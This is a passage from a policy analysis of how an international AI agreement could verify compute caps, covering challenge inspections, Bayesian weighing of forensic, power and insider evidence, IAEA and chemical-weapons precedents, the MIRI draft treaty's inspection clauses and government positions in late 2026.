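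Interviews could tell inspectors where to look for these records. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI. But under the chemical rules, representatives of the inspected state are present when inspectors question staff, so an employee might not dare contradict the official account. Inspectors might learn more from asking several technicians separately about routine matters, such as which halls had the most failures, than from asking anyone about a secret run.

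The team has only 84 hours, so it should first copy the records that someone could still delete, and then count the chips. It may not find direct proof of a violation. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun", such as filled chemical munitions, but might find a pattern of anomalies that strongly suggested one. At a data centre, that pattern might consist of missing job records, unexplained electricity use and repairs to supposedly idle chips.

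### When inspectors find nothing

An inspection that finds nothing is more convincing if inspectors would probably have found any violation that occurred at the site. In the earlier example of four linked claims, there is a 51% chance before the inspection that an illegal run took place in the country and a 41% chance that it took place at the chosen site. The example here also assumes that inspectors never mistake lawful work for a violation.

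| Chance of detecting a run that took place at the site | Chance it took place there after inspectors find nothing | Chance it took place anywhere in the country |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 47% |
| 50% | 26% | 39% |
| 90% | 6% | 23% |

Even a very thorough inspection leaves a 23% chance that an illegal run took place in the country, mostly because the accuser may have chosen the wrong building. A weak inspection barely changes the original suspicion. The 20% row might apply if the host had five days to delete files and then covered most of its servers.

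A finding that clears a site is much stronger if it shows that the site could not have done the training. If a building has too little power for the run, missing files do not weaken the finding, unless the building was only one of several sites used. Inspectors should therefore distinguish between showing that a site could not have done the training and finding no sign that it did.

Chemical weapons inspections also give reason for caution. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, Sellström, who worked as a UN inspector in both countries, lists the difficulty of detecting much illicit activity among the main challenges. OPCW teams began working in Syria in 2013 and were still following new leads to undeclared items more than a decade later. The OPCW (2026) reports that in August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the Assad government told it about items at one location. Inspectors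 had to postpone a visit because the site was not safe, and went only after Syria provided security information in January 2026.

### Separating findings from judgments

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention limits the inspectors' final report to factual findings and an assessment of the access and cooperation they received, because the Executive Council judges compliance. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), describes this as a clear division of responsibilities between the OPCW's institutions.

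The assessment of access matters because finding no evidence means more if inspectors saw every rack than if they saw only half of them. The host can ask the OPCW to keep confidential information out of the report, and the Technical Secretariat keeps the details behind the findings in an appendix. The Director-General sends the report to all member states, along with the views of the accuser and the accused.

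An AI inspection report could follow the same pattern. It might record that a site had 3,400 H100s, that it used 10 gigawatt-hours in three months, that job records were missing for 11 days, and that the host refused access to 40 racks. It should not say that the state had broken the compute cap.

A compute estimate is harder to classify, because it depends on assumptions as well as facts. Inspectors should be able to include one if they give the method, the range and the assumptions. For example, they might report that the site used enough electricity for a run of up to 10^25 FLOP, and say whether they found evidence that such a run took place. The council should decide whether generating artificial training text counts towards the cap, because that is a legal question. If inspectors chose a definition without saying so, their figure could settle the case before the council had discussed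 it.

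## Combining weak indicators into a case for inspection

A forensic compute estimate, an odd electricity bill and a tip from an employee may together justify an inspection even if each is too weak to do so alone. An accuser can't simply count them, though, because the weight of each depends on how often it turns up when nobody has broken the agreement and on whether it is independent of the others.

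The standard method for this is Bayesian updating. The analyst starts with a probability that a violation occurred, called the prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of a violation divided by the probability of no violation. A probability of 20% is therefore odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

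odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | violation) / P(evidence | no violation)

The vertical bar means "given". Evidence equally common among violators and lawful developers has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio below 1 lowers them. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, uses the statistician I. J. Good's term "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of this ratio.

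### An invented case

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an inspectorate screens 1,000 AI models, of which 20 (2%) are undeclared and over the compute cap. Its forensic test flags 90% of the violators and 5% of the others, or 18 violators and 49 lawful models. Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, or 27%, are violators. The test is rarely wrong about any one model, but most of the models it flags are lawful because lawful models far outnumber violators.

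Analysts then find an unexplained power load at the data centre that one flagged developer uses. If such loads appear at 40% of violators' sites and 10% of other sites, the likelihood ratio is 4. Finally, an employee reports a secret training run. Such reports are five times as common when a secret run has taken place.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
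| None | | 0.02 | 2% |
| Forensic flag | 18 | 0.37 | 27% |
| Unexplained power load | 4 | 1.47 | 60% |
| Insider report | 5 | 7.35 | 88% |

The order of the evidence makes no difference. Without the flag, the power load and the insider report would raise the probability to only 29%.

### When the indicators are not independent

Multiplying these ratios is valid only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. The ratio of 4 for the power load compares violators with lawful developers in general. The analysts need the ratio among developers whose models they have already flagged, which may be much lower.

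Suppose the analysts looked at power use only because of the flag, and they checked five data centres that the developer might have used. Each has a 10% chance of showing an unexplained load for innocent reasons. If the developer is innocent, the analysts have a 41% chance of finding at least one unexplained load. If the developer is guilty, the chance is 61%, because the site of the secret run has a 40% chance of showing one. The ratio of these chances is about 1.5, which lowers the final probability from 88% to 73%. If the employee was also just repeating what they had heard about the flag, their report would add nothing and the probability would be 36%.

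Wider searches make this worse. The LessWrong post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining as much scattered data as possible to find rogue data centres. This could reveal sites that would otherwise go unnoticed, but with 50 sites to check, analysts would be more than 99% likely to find at least one unexplained load even if no one had done anything wrong. They can limit the problem by deciding which sites and months to check, and what counts as unexplained, before looking at the data.

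Indicators can also share an innocent cause. A lawful training run just below the cap uses a lot of power and produces a large model, which the forensic test is more likely to flag by mistake. Lawful developers flagged by the test would therefore have unusual power loads more often than other lawful developers, even if the analysts checked only one site.

The same problem arises when several laboratories estimate a model's training compute. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for what k estimates are worth if their errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between any two:

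equivalent number of independent estimates = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the errors in five laboratories' estimates have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the laboratories all guess the number of training tokens in the same way, the five estimates together are as informative as about 1.7 independent ones. Even a thousand such estimates would be as informative as slightly fewer than two. If each laboratory's standard error is a factor of two, averaging the five estimates reduces it to a factor of about 1.7, compared with about 1.4 if the errors were independent.

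Counting each source only once, as a precaution, can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues simulated cases in which two sources each gave three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source have a combined likelihood ratio of 6.4 if their errors are independent, 2.9 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 1.9 if the reports are exact copies. An analyst who counted the source once would use 1.9 in all three cases.

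Shao and colleagues also tested whether telling AI models to count each source once helps them combine such reports, which matters if an inspectorate uses AI to sort its evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases where the errors were independent, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. Analysts therefore need to estimate how closely sources are related instead of relying on a blanket rule.

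Reanalyzing the same data does not create new evidence. *Phantom Evidence* cites the data-processing inequality, a mathematical result showing that the output of an analysis cannot contain more information about the truth than the original data. Rerunning the same code on the same weights can reveal a mistake, but a matching answer adds no new evidence about the developer.

Evidence from different parts of a training run is more likely to be independent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat every verification tool as imperfect and recommend combining tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers: security features in AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A developer that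 tampered with its power meters would still have to keep its engineers quiet. But if one engineer used the whistleblower programme and was also recruited by intelligence officers, two layers would rely on the same person.

### A violation somewhere and a violation at this site

The 88% in the invented case is the probability that the developer broke the agreement somewhere, not necessarily at the site inspectors would visit. It covers only the first two of the four linked claims, that the model exceeded the cap and that the run was undeclared. If the claims about the country and the site are each 80% likely given the ones before them, as in the earlier example, the probability of a violation at the named site is about 56%. With the lower ratio for the power load, it is 47%.

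The indicators also support different claims. The forensic flag is evidence about the model, not the building. A power load is evidence mainly about one building, because a training run elsewhere would not make a load at this building more likely. An insider's account could support all four claims or only one, depending on whether the insider saw the job records or heard colleagues talking about a big model.

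The IAEA can also act on an allegation only if it names a location that inspectors can reach and check, according to *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020), a study by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the IAEA usually finds secret sites: national intelligence agencies volunteer tips, the IAEA analyses them with its own limited information, and it investigates once it has identified a suspect site.

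### When an inspection is worth the cost

Let p be the probability of a violation at the named site, N the harm done by a needless inspection and M the harm done by missing a violation. Suppose first that inspectors would always detect a real violation. If they go, the expected harm is (1 − p)N, because the inspection is needless with probability 1 − p. If they stay at home, the expected harm is pM. Inspecting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)N, which rearranges to

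p > N / (N + M)

If missing a violation is four times as harmful as a needless inspection, the threshold is 1/5, the 20% used in the earlier examples. If inspectors would detect a real violation only with probability d, dM replaces M in the formula and the threshold rises.

The table applies the rule to the invented case. The column for the flag alone assumes that separate evidence supports the country and the site, again at 80% each.

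| Harm of a missed violation relative to a needless inspection | Threshold | Flag alone (17%) | All three, with the load found by searching five sites (47%) | All three, independent (56%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | No | No | No |
| Equal | 50% | No | No | Inspect |
| 4 times | 20% | No | Inspect | Inspect |
| 19 times | 5% | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |

If the two harms are equal, the decision depends on whether the analysts noticed that their search had weakened the power evidence. If a missed violation is 19 times as harmful, the decision is the same either way.

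Before collecting any evidence, analysts can calculate how strong it must be to justify requesting an inspection. *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026), a paper on radio signals, gives the general rule as a threshold for the likelihood ratio, and its version allows for harm from correct decisions too. If correct decisions cause no harm, the combined likelihood ratio must exceed the odds against a violation multiplied by N/M. With a 2% prior and a missed violation four times as harmful as an unnecessary inspection, it must exceed 49/4, or about 12. If only 0.5% of models were violators, it would have to exceed about 50. These figures apply when the violation's location is already known, so a request that must also establish the site needs stronger evidence.

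The parties to a dispute judge the harms differently. The accused state bears most of the harm of a needless inspection (N), so an accuser that considered only its own interests would set N close to zero and inspect on almost any evidence. Members of an agreement could reduce this problem by settling the values, or the threshold itself, before they know who will accuse whom.

The parties to an AI agreement might not agree on how much uncertainty to accept. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The governments never settled on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only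 kind that required inspections.

A case that falls short of the threshold for an inspection may still justify a less intrusive step. If a needless confidential question does one hundredth of the harm of a missed violation, a 1% probability of a violation is enough to justify asking. In the invented case, the inspectorate could write to the developers of all 67 flagged models, although 49 of them would have done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest a permanent commission of experts to handle such questions. The next step would be a focused investigation, in which inspectors sample more chips, sites or staff in the suspicious area than they could sample everywhere.

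Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties to deter a state from committing several violations that each remain ambiguous. If a state has three unrelated cases, each with a 27% chance of being a real violation, the chance that at least one is real is about 61%. That would not justify inspecting any single site, but it might justify closer monitoring of the whole country.

### How the IAEA combines its information

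Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, in *IAEA Safeguards*, describe how the agency tied its conclusions to four numbers: the quantity of missing material that matters, the time allowed to detect a loss, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm. After the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea, the agency began to evaluate each state as a whole.

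The IAEA now uses three kinds of information, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014): the state's own reports, findings from inspectors and laboratories, and outside information such as scientific papers, satellite images and tips from other governments. The first two kinds make up the great majority of it. In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in nuclear accounting reports alone.

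Much of the work is comparing records that different people made for different purposes. Staff match one country's reported exports with another's imports. They also compare the depleted uranium that a state reports with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some hospital machines use it as shielding. An AI inspectorate could likewise compare a developer's declared runs with chip sales, electricity use and the cloud provider's accounts.

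The agency has an evaluation group for each state, made up of people with different specialities. The group looks for inconsistencies and decides what to follow up. Its division and an internal committee then review its report, which also goes through a separate quality check before the Director General presents conclusions to the Board.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets numerical targets for declared material, with detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20% depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared activities, it sets the level of effort only in general terms. According to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, the agency needs "sufficiently high confidence" to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It does not publish a probability that a state has a secret programme. AI inspectors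 would probably have the same difficulty, because they could measure how often their tests catch cheating in a declared run but not how many secret runs they have missed.

The Physical Model, the IAEA's internal encyclopedia of nuclear technology, rates each indicator as strong, medium or weak, according to *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021). The rating depends on how specific a material, piece of equipment or technique is to one step in producing nuclear fuel or weapons material, which makes it close to a likelihood ratio expressed in words. Staff and consultants assign the ratings from their own expertise.

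Reed and Feldman would also rate how necessary each item is. For example, a state can make the rotors of uranium centrifuges from either a special steel or carbon fibre, so it does not strictly need either material. Finding a specific indicator is strong evidence of a violation because such indicators are rare among innocent states. If a necessary indicator is absent, that is strong evidence against a violation, since nearly every violation would include it.

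At a data centre, fast connections between many chips would rate high on necessity, and early checkpoints of the suspect model would rate high on specificity.

Researchers already combine indicators to map data centres. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe, Epoch AI used public documents and earlier research to find candidate sites, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. It located sites that hold 15% of the world's leading AI chips, although it looked only for large data centres.

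The IAEA's approach has a fairly good record, though it is based on few cases. Baker finds that the agency's older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while its newer system, which gives inspectors broader access, has had no known major failure. States have made only a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, and any undetected attempt would not appear in the record.

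### Invented priors and false precision

The obvious objection to Bayesian updating is that nobody knows the prior, because no one can count secret training runs. The 2% in the invented case could as easily be 0.5% or 10%.

| Prior | Flag alone | All three, with the load found by searching | All three, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 40% | 64% |
| 2% | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 67% | 94% | 98% |

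An accuser could choose whichever prior gave the answer it wanted. But a council that avoids numbers still relies on some belief about how common cheating is, and an unstated belief is harder to challenge. One solution is for the accuser to present only the likelihood ratios, so that each council member can apply its own prior and see whether the evidence would change its mind.

The likelihood ratios are uncertain too. The hypothetical test has a 5% false alarm rate, but nobody has measured such a rate for an estimate of training compute. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 5%, a laboratory would have to test 59 lawful models without a false alarm, and those models would have to resemble the suspect one. No comparable test exists for an insider's report.

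A single figure such as 88% therefore looks more exact than it is. If the prior ranges from 0.5% to 10%, the ratio for the power load from 1.5 to 4, and the ratio for the insider from 2 to 5, the final probability ranges from 21% to 98%. That range is too wide to settle much by itself, but the council can use it to see which assumption matters most, here the prior, and whether any plausible combination would fall below the threshold for an inspection.

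*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies a more formal version of this approach to an arms control inspection. A Bayesian network is a diagram that connects uncertain claims by their probabilities. It can combine measured data with experts' subjective beliefs, and the paper suggests that diplomats may be able to follow the diagram. They could then dispute a particular link, such as the one between the power load and the training run, instead of the final probability.

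A usable report also has to state what evidence is missing. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which concerns undisclosed AI writing in academic publishing, recommends stating the prior assumptions, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability. Where violations are rare and there is little evidence, it recommends answering "insufficient evidence", because most accusations would be wrong and would harm people who had followed the rules. An AI inspectorate should be able to give the same answer without seeming to clear the developer.

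### Selective sources

A better method of combining indicators cannot correct for evidence an accuser chose to leave out. In 2014 Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative on the IAEA's Board, complained that the agency seemed to expect states to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He also worried that the agency could become an international body for analysing intelligence.

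The IAEA responds that it checks outside information before acting on it. Yukiya Amano, then its head, said in 2019 that such information was sometimes "simply wrong" and that the agency took none of it at face value. VCDNP cites the documents used to support the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, which the agency quickly found were not authentic. The agency also says it always raises outside information with the state concerned first, and that this resolves most cases.

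This works well against forged evidence but only partly against selective evidence, because a case built entirely on genuine documents can still be misleading. Suppose analysts checked the suspect data centre in the invented case and found no unexplained load. Since 60% of violators and 90% of others would show none, the likelihood ratio is about 0.67, and the probability after the forensic flag falls from 27% to 20%. A government that withheld this result would overstate its case without saying anything false. An agreement could require governments requesting an inspection to list the searches that found nothing as well as those that found something, though this would be hard to enforce for secret intelligence.

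An accuser should also estimate how well each innocent explanation listed in its request fits the evidence, because this can greatly change the result. The invented test flags 5% of lawful models overall, but it might flag half of the lawful models fine-tuned from another developer's large model. If the suspect model was fine-tuned this way, the flag's likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, instead of 18. With the same 2% prior, the probability of a violation would be under 4%.

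A separate team should review the case, because people who have spent weeks building it are badly placed to do so. The reviewers could assess each indicator before seeing the others, so that a striking forensic result is less likely to influence how they read an ambiguous electricity bill. For tests of verification methods, Daley recommends independent replication, confidence intervals and disclosed funding, with a panel that both sides trust for the parts that must stay secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The judge could send a case back because two of its three indicators came from the same source, even if each was sound.

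## Inspection clauses in draft AI agreements

Existing treaties give different bodies the job of deciding whether a combined case is strong enough. Researchers have also drafted rules for AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most complete draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. MIRI is an American research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

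### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Training for many existing models exceeded the 10^24 limit. The draft's commentary estimates about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The ban covers only new training, so an estimate above the limit would not prove a violation unless the accuser could also show that the training took place after the agreement began.

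Further training of an older model has its own cap of 10^23 FLOP. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 up to that cap would add about 3% to its original training compute, which is too little for any forensic method to detect.

The head of the agreement's technical body could also change the caps immediately for security reasons, and the change could last up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. An accuser would therefore need to compare its estimate with the cap in force on the day of the run.

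The draft's limit on hardware may be easier to enforce than the cap. It forbids clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer that secretly finished such a run within a year must have broken the hardware rule too. Inspectors who found 300 unregistered H100s would have proof of a violation without reconstructing what the chips had done.

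### From a question to an inspection

Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another must first notify it. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to clarify the matter, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a reply. According to the commentary, digital developments spread quickly, and even five days may be too long.

If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The Council can also propose one itself, based on the technical body's analysis. Either way, the draft requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". It defines dangerous AI activities, which include training runs above the cap, but does not define "credible". The wording seems broad enough to cover a university's estimate of a model's training compute, which a rule like the test-ban treaty's might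 exclude.

Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the team in. Officials may watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles leaving it, which is stricter than the rules for chemical weapons inspections. But the clause does not mention network connections, through which a developer could send out its training records.

Two other provisions limit inspections. The inspected state must approve the inspectors, although the technical body would keep lists of people whom states had already accepted. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. If 40 of the 67 flagged models in the earlier hypothetical case came from one country, each from a separate site, inspectors could count on visiting at most 20 of those sites in a year and would have to settle the remaining cases by other means.

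### How the accused can block a request

The Council must agree to a challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Nothing in the draft stops the accused state from taking part in the decision. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, whichever state requested it and however strong the evidence.

Excluding the accused from the vote would not solve this. On a council of two, only the accuser would be left, so every request would pass.

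An earlier version accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under its *Article X*, a majority of the Executive Council could approve an inspection. On a council of two, a majority is both members, so the accused could still block a request. On a council of five, the accused would need two other members on its side to block one. The earlier version had the same 24-hour deadline and limit of 20 inspections a year, but its inspectors would have worked for a new international agency. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the consensus rule.

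A political argument for consensus is that the United States and China might refuse to join an agreement that let other countries send inspectors into their data centres, and the agreement would be of little use without them. Under the November draft, both countries are also expected to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and neither may interfere with the other's satellites and other technical means.

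A state that blocks an inspection would also risk retaliation. If there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes. These must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, a state must first try measures such as sanctions. The Council reviews cyber and military actions, but a state does not need the Council's consent beforehand.

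The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Read literally, it could therefore allow a credible forensic estimate to support a unilateral attack, but not an inspection unless the accused agrees. It would be safer to make an inspection the easier option than an attack.

### Other proposals and their caps

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. Only four set a compute cap. These are MIRI's proposal, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

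| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Monitoring or licence above (FLOP) | Challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | Yes |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | None | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | No |

The highest of these caps is a thousand times the lowest. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed MIRI's cap but would not need a licence under *A Narrow Path*. The cap also affects how easily an accuser could find the training site. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 320,000 H100s and 450 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP of the same length would need only 0.45 megawatts, so challenge inspections matter more under the two proposals with the lower caps.

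*A Narrow Path* would also limit computing speed to 10^19 operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human* to 10^20. These are the peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, respectively. Inspectors could check such a limit by counting chips, even after a run had ended.

The other four proposals focus on verification methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposals by Harack and colleagues at Oxford and by Baker and colleagues both include resident inspectors and challenge inspections. Harack and colleagues list proving a negative among the main difficulties of AI verification, because it is much harder to show that a country has no secret training run than to confirm one it has declared. Baker and colleagues' expert commission and focused investigations, described earlier, would come between a first suspicion and a challenge inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten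 leave open what should trigger a response to a violation and who should decide on that response.

The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would avoid the political decision altogether. A monitoring network would look for anomalies in data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and in reports that companies volunteered. The proposal does not define an anomaly, and it lists calibrating the triggers as remaining work. Its data sources do not include analysis of finished models, so an agreement would have to add forensic estimates.

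Under Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together.

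### One finding under three rules

Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP is in force and a company in state B publishes the weights of a new model. A government laboratory in state A estimates that the model's training used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 90% range of a factor of three either way. If nothing else is known about the model, the chance that it exceeded the cap is about 98%. Suppose also that, if it did, there is an 80% chance that the run was undeclared, and that, if it was also undeclared, there is an 80% chance that it took place in B.

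A 90-day run of this size would need about 1,300 H100s and 1.8 megawatts. If five buildings in B could have hosted it and nothing distinguishes them, each has about a 13% chance of being the site, which is below the 20% threshold from the earlier example.

Suppose A also has an employee's account and an unexplained electricity load, both pointing to the same building. If this evidence is ten times as likely when the run took place there as when it did not, the probability for that building rises to about 59%.

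| Rule | Estimate alone (13%) | With evidence for one building (59%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds unless three-quarters of the council block it | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Proceeds if 30 of 51 council members approve | Probably stalls | May pass |
| Proceeds if every council member agrees, including B | B can block it | B can block it |
| Automatic trigger | Depends on the trigger | Depends on the trigger |

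If an inspection proceeds unless the council blocks it, the estimate alone is probably enough to trigger one. Council members could hardly call a careful calculation frivolous, so the inspection would go ahead with about a seven in eight chance of targeting the wrong building. This rule is also the most open to abuse, because State A could use the estimate to justify inspecting whichever of the five buildings it most wanted to see inside.

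A rule that requires approval would probably stop the weak case, but the stronger case could also fail if enough of B's trading partners abstained. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, the quality of the evidence doesn't affect the outcome when B sits on the Council.

If an automatic trigger applied to any estimate whose whole range was above the cap, it would apply to this one, because the range starts at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The inspectorate would then have to choose between the five buildings. A trigger based on electricity data could identify a building, but 1.8 megawatts might not stand out from the demand of ordinary businesses.

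Automatic triggers are open to a different kind of abuse. A rival could train a model, upload it anonymously and make it look like the work of a company in B. If no person had to approve the inspection, the forgery might trigger one. Registered developers could sign their models cryptographically, but a missing signature would not prove that a model was forged, since a cheating developer would have no reason to sign a secret model.

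### A graded scheme

An agreement could require stronger evidence for each more intrusive step, rather than rely on a single rule. The table shows one way to do this.

| Evidence | What it justifies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A forensic estimate whose whole range is above the cap, repeated by a second laboratory | Confidential questions, a duty to preserve records, and a request for specific records | The accuser |
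| An inadequate answer, or a second indicator from an independent source | Staff interviews and tests of the training record | The agreement's technical staff |
| Independent corroboration and a specific location | Entry to the site within 24 hours | Nobody has to approve it, but a panel without members from either state can stop it |

In the example, the estimate alone implies about a 63% chance of an undeclared run above the cap somewhere in B. That justifies asking for the token count and chip records, but not entering a building that has only a 13% chance of being the site of the run. If state A also had the employee's account and the electricity data, it could request entry. If the developer answered the questions convincingly, for example by showing that an independent party had held a hash of the weights since before the agreement, the case would end without an inspection.

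An accuser that already had a location could go straight to the last step, because going through the earlier steps would warn the developer in the cases where surprise matters most.

An agreement between two states would have no neutral members to sit on a panel. The states could appoint outside experts in advance, or each could have a small yearly quota of inspections that the other could not block. A quota would discourage weak requests, because a state that used up its inspections on guesses would have none left when it found good evidence. Negotiators would still have to agree on the number of inspections, which the American and Soviet governments failed to do in 1963.

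### Delay and secrecy

The main objection to a graded scheme is that it takes time. During a five-day exchange of questions, a developer could delete files and might even manage to move 1,300 H100s, which fill about 40 racks at 32 chips per rack. A duty to preserve records would help only if the developer obeyed it or someone outside the company held copies.

Longer delays could defeat the purpose of an agreement to pause AI development. Gan models how long a paused country would have to respond if a rival secretly resumed. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheating country could catch up faster the later it resumes. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch the leader if it resumes at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumes after two years. By comparison, the IAEA took about seven months to formally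 request an inspection in North Korea's case.

Some of this time would pass before anyone asked a question, because a forensic estimate can't be made until the model exists. Fixed deadlines could limit the rest. Under the MIRI draft, notice, clarification and access could take as little as six days, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. A graded scheme should treat silence as an inadequate answer and move to the next step automatically.

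On the other hand, a scheme that resolved most suspicions by asking questions could make monitoring cheaper. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep a pause going for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

Requiring corroboration also conflicts with secrecy, because a government might drop a sound case to protect its source. The MIRI draft does not fully resolve this conflict. It protects informants' identities except where disclosure is strictly necessary, but it also requires the technical body to give all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese cluster to that body might reasonably fear that China would receive the report. A graded scheme could let a few neutral reviewers examine such evidence and tell everyone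 else only whether it met the standard.

Some violations would never produce a forensic estimate. A state that had trained a forbidden model for its own use would have no reason to publish the weights or sell access. The scheme would therefore also have to accept an informant's account or satellite images as grounds for opening a case.

Critics who doubt that China would comply could object that every extra step gives it another chance to stall. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent enforcement. This is an argument for short deadlines and against any rule that gives the accused party a veto.

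### Government positions in December 2026

No major government has publicly proposed a compute cap with challenge inspections. The EU, the United States and Britain have not even set up independent technical checks of the compute figures that developers report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Britain has put forward the most ambitious of the current government plans. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

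- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good

The third aim comes closest to verification, but it concerns how companies manage risk. The announcement mentions neither a compute cap nor a right for one country to inspect another. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

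The Trump administration rejects centralised international control of AI. The G20 adopted a text on AI at a meeting in North Carolina in September, and *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth.

Washington has been more open to exchanging information with China. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal did not include controls on chip exports, and by the next day China had not said whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

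China has presented itself as willing to cooperate on global AI governance since at least 2017, in official statements that MIRI has collected. It announced a new AI dialogue with the United States as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* was published. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would also be a much bigger step than agreeing to talk.

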